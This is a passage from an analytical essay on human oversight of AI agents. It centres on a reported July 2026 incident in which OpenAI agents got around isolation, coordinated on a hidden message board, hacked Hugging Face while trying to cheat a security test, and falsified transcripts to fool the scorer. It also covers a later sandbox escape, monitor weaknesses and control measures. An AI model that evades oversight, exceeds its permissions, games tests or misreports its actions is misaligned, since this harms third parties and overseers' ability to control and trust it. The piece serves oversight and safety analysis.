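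The fallback doesn't cover the most important errors, because the user learns about actions that auto mode blocks but gets no prompt for the ones it wrongly allows. Asking the user to approve allowed actions as well would bring back the flood of prompts, and Anthropic's testers caught only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode missed. The monitor that Hossain and colleagues built to work out the consequences of an action has a similar limit. It detected 89.2 per cent of the violations in their tests, and a reviewer who relied on its summaries would get no warning of the rest.

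People would be better used checking samples of what the software has allowed. No agent would have to wait for their answer, and they could insert commands known to be dangerous to measure how many the software misses. Anthropic's experiment was a test of this kind, but customers have to rely on the company's own account of it. An outside auditor who chose the commands and published both them and the false alarms would provide much stronger evidence. The auditor would need to repeat the test whenever Anthropic changed either model.

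Less depends on any one check when an agent's actions can be undone. Zhong and colleagues built a file system called YoloFS, which holds an agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them. It shows the agent what each command changed, so the agent can undo mistakes, and it prompts the user before allowing access to sensitive files. Agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden side effects. In the other three, the changes were still on hold, so the user could reject them.

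This gives the user until the end of the session to review a command, instead of only the instant before it runs. The user also judges what the command did rather than what it might do, which is much easier. But YoloFS can't undo sending an email or reading a password, so those actions still need a check in advance. The test also didn't show whether a tired user would spot the three remaining mistakes in the final review. A short session might leave ten changed files to look through, but an agent that runs for days could leave thousands, and the user would again be approving them in bulk.

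## The July 2026 agent incident at OpenAI: finding out days later

A programmer who stops approving a coding agent's commands can still watch it work. But in July 2026, OpenAI had tens of thousands of agents working through a security test, some of them for days, and nobody was following what they did. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents off the internet and isolated from one another, but some of them got around both restrictions. On 11–13 July, while looking for ways to cheat on the test, they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July.

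Most of the details come from two reports from 26 August, a technical report by OpenAI and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Three researchers from METR, which tests advanced AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, wrote the second report. They studied the agents' records but not OpenAI's response, so the account of what OpenAI's staff saw and did comes from the company itself.

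### The warnings before the attack

The test, called ExploitGym, measures whether an agent can find and exploit security flaws in software. OpenAI's staff had seen agents misbehave in training and testing weeks before the attack.

| Date | What people saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | In early July, the leaders handling the outage were still unaware of the board |
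| 27 June | A security alert led responders to a test run whose agents were using a message board | On-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the run |
| 5 July | An internal service had failed under the agents' activity, and responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it | Rebuilt the service and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 17 July | OpenAI learned of Hugging Face's announcement | Asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its own data |
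| 19 July | An alert showed unusual activity on internal accounts | Began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | Responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored | Contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of them |

Unlike Knight Capital's staff, who never read the emails that named their faulty routine, OpenAI's staff investigated the alert of 27 June and correctly linked it to agents in a test. They had two weeks to act before the attack began, but they did not recognise what the message board meant. A test of hacking skills produces suspicious activity by design, which may have made the alert seem less serious.

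Luck played a large part in the discovery. The alert on 19 July concerned an attack on OpenAI's own systems, and at first nothing connected it to Hugging Face. If the agents had left OpenAI's systems alone after 13 July, the company might have taken much longer to find out. Hugging Face couldn't identify the attacker and had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

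OpenAI's supervision didn't end the attack either. Many of the agents, including all 11 that METR identified as the attack's most important coordinators, had stopped by early 12 July. METR thinks some unexpected external process probably shut them down, but doesn't know what it was. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

### Why nobody could follow the agents live

About 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. At ten seconds each, reading them would take

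70,000 × 10 seconds = 700,000 seconds ≈ 194 hours

The board was active for about 121 hours in that period, so two people reading around the clock at ten seconds per item could have kept up on average. But most items would have taken longer. About 6,000 of them were files, and many of the messages were strings of abbreviations that METR found hard to interpret without a lot of context.

A supervisor would have needed an agent's transcript, the record of its reasoning and actions, to understand what it was doing. METR received about 1,300 transcripts, most of them many millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). Even a transcript of two million tokens is roughly 1.5 million words and takes 100 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Reading 1,300 of that length would take one person about 65 years of full-time work.

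METR's researchers had six days at OpenAI, so they used AI agents to do most of the reading. These agents produced over a thousand pages of analysis, made errors that the researchers sometimes caught only much later, and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. METR's agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR found no sign that its agents had lied but wasn't confident it would have noticed.

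The transcripts were not entirely reliable either, because in about 7 per cent of them agents had falsified the record of some of their actions. The cases METR found were small, obvious tests, and the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer rather than people. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed altered the logs its monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, unless METR's transcripts differed from those logs.

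These numbers explain why nobody could follow the agents' work, but not why the board stayed unnoticed. A person needed to read only one message to find out that supposedly isolated agents were talking to each other. OpenAI already had software that could read agents' reasoning and alert staff. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the software ran on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on these tests.

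OpenAI says that the current version of its detection software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That would have been ample warning, since the agents took almost 13 hours to get from their first commands on a Hugging Face server to control of several groups of servers. But OpenAI had improved the software's detection of this kind of behaviour after studying the incident, so success on the same incident is weak evidence that it would catch the next one. Someone also has to act on an alert, and nobody acted on the one on 27 June.

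### Pausing a whole company's training

After the discovery, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. Staff checked each type of work before letting it resume, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For two weeks, the company also paused reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful behaviour) on its latest models intended for release. It held back its largest planned run for longer, and a later OpenAI post dates the restart to 28 August.

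A pause of this kind works at the policy level, covering every run of a certain type, so nobody has to know which run is dangerous. Similarly, Knight could have disconnected its router without finding the faulty server. Engineers can also stop training safely, because they can save the model and continue later. But the pause came after the attack, so it could only give OpenAI time to make repairs.

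OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing needed to investigate the attack had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, not counting the delayed training. In August, Mia Glaese, who leads OpenAI's safety and alignment work, said the company was "very far from everything running back to normal", according to Forkast.

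The larger loss for a company that pauses may be the time it loses to its competitors, which makes a voluntary pause an unreliable safeguard. Anthropic had promised to pause training if its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, but it withdrew that commitment in February 2026 (Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026)). After OpenAI's announcement in August, Anthropic said its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause (Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026)).

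On 20 September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI halted training of its most capable models, its second pause within weeks. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that OpenAI announced the pause hours after disclosing other incidents, in which agents had gone beyond their instructions on government websites. But TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) notes that OpenAI's report links the pause to the 20 September escape. According to the TechSpot headline, the company's kill switch also failed.

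Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes OpenAI as saying that training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, which puts the start of the pause on the day of the escape. In July, OpenAI began stopping the agents eight days after the first break-in at Hugging Face. The August repairs did not keep every model contained, but OpenAI seems to have noticed this escape much sooner than the July one. OpenAI told Condon's news agency that it expects to "hit pause" again.

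### Controls short of a pause

OpenAI also describes controls that let most work continue. Software now examines a model's reasoning and its whole sequence of actions, not just single steps. A check that needs little computing runs constantly and passes anything suspicious to slower, more thorough checks. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the cost of the computing it covers. It has also restricted which networks and shared services agents can reach, and has been building tools that stop all runs of a certain test or type of agent.

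OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of its software detecting a problem. The most useful change may be the rule for the most serious alerts, under which staff then have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false and are otherwise expected to pause the activity. On 27 June, on-call staff considered whether they had to stop the run. Under the new rule, they would have had to show that the alert was false. They couldn't have done so, because they had already confirmed that agents were using an improvised message board.

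In November, OpenAI announced a central stop system called Control Room. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, it stops a model within 35 seconds of the decision to intervene. If Control Room fails, it blocks all requests to the models it covers until it works again. OpenAI also checks continuously for models running outside it. This check matters because on 29 July the company found a copy from the model family behind the attack still running, six days after staff had reported all such copies shut down.

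OpenAI wants to cut the 35 seconds to zero, but the time before the decision matters far more:

30 minutes + 30 minutes + 35 seconds ≈ 61 minutes

Removing the 35 seconds would shorten this by about 1 per cent. The first 30 minutes begin only when the software detects something. CNews' *Создан «стоп-кран» для ChatGPT на случай его выхода из-под контроля* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI's agents taking over a German wiki for programmers in the spring, which became public only in September.

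Stopping a model doesn't undo what it has done. In July, responders had to delete 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and then rebuild the affected systems.

### What has changed since October

When training resumed on 1 October, OpenAI barred the models from the internet. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI addestra l’AI senza Internet dopo le evasioni degli agenti* describes the replacement, an offline world with copies of web pages, a search index and a message board. The agents can search and collaborate there without reaching anyone else's systems. However, they lose the experience of browsing the live web, which helps make agents more capable.

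Before restarting training, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their sandboxes. They succeeded, reached the live internet and found ways to communicate across barriers. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and said it had found no easy route to the internet that would also have hidden the agents from its monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that an outside review by METR and Redwood Research found several new vulnerabilities, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

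By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. It found these cases by reviewing old records, so the delay in July was probably not unusual.

### Deciding before the run and checking afterwards

If people can't follow a run while it happens, they can use anticipatory oversight, which means setting the scope, permissions and stopping conditions beforehand and inspecting the records afterwards. This is the role of a human over the loop. OpenAI has adopted part of this approach. Any job in which a model acts as an agent now needs an approved safety case, which is a written argument that the job is safe to run.

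Better decisions about scope might have prevented much of the trouble in July. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and the test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of those are impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so each was about 47 times as likely to come up as any other task. OpenAI couldn't simply remove them, because the test is meant to show when a model can do something new. But it could have let agents report that a task seemed impossible and stop, which it now trains them to do.

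A stopping condition can also limit how long an agent works. The agents that used the most reasoning were the most likely to join the board. According to another OpenAI post, earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, while a newer one often kept trying. A developer who relied on models stopping at restrictions would now have to write that as an explicit rule.

Another option is to pause every run at fixed intervals until a person renews it. If someone spent two minutes on each of 20,000 agents every six hours, this would take

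20,000 × 2 minutes / 6 hours ≈ 111 reviewers

on duty at all times. A sample is more realistic. METR says only that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, so the table assumes 20,000, with a reviewer who checks the records of 50 at random for messages to other agents.

| When | Agents that had used the board | Chance that the sample includes one |
|---|---|---|
| Six hours after the first message | 76 | 17% |
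| When the attack began | At least 533 | At least 74% |
| By 13 July | About 1,200 | 95% |

A daily sample would therefore probably have revealed the board before the attack, though probably not on the first evening. The reviewer would need software to search such long records, and would have to recognise that some of the text was a message. Once METR's researchers knew the board's name, they could find nearly all the agents that had used it with a simple text search.

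One objection is that nobody can foresee what thousands of agents will meet in several days of work, so a list of forbidden actions can't cover everything they might do. Before the July run, OpenAI had cut off internet access, separated the agents and told them which method to use. The agents got past all of these limits through a service that OpenAI had provided for installing software. In September, a configuration error was enough to let agents past their limits.

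A limit can refer to a result instead of a method. A rule such as "stop the run if an agent contacts anything outside the test" doesn't require anyone to predict how the agent will do it. Likewise, once MCAS's designers had limited how far the system could push the nose down, they didn't have to foresee every sensor fault. In September, OpenAI's monitoring software detected the escape even though nobody had anticipated that gap.

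This answers much of the objection, but the rule works only if agents can't disable or evade the software that enforces it, and METR and Redwood found a way the agents might have done so. The rule also covers only results that someone has thought to forbid. Anything else has to show up in the records, and people have to read them before they start the next run. The Decoder reports that METR acknowledges a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months. In July, OpenAI resumed testing two days after it found that someone had taken control of an internal service, and within another day or so the agents had built a new message board.
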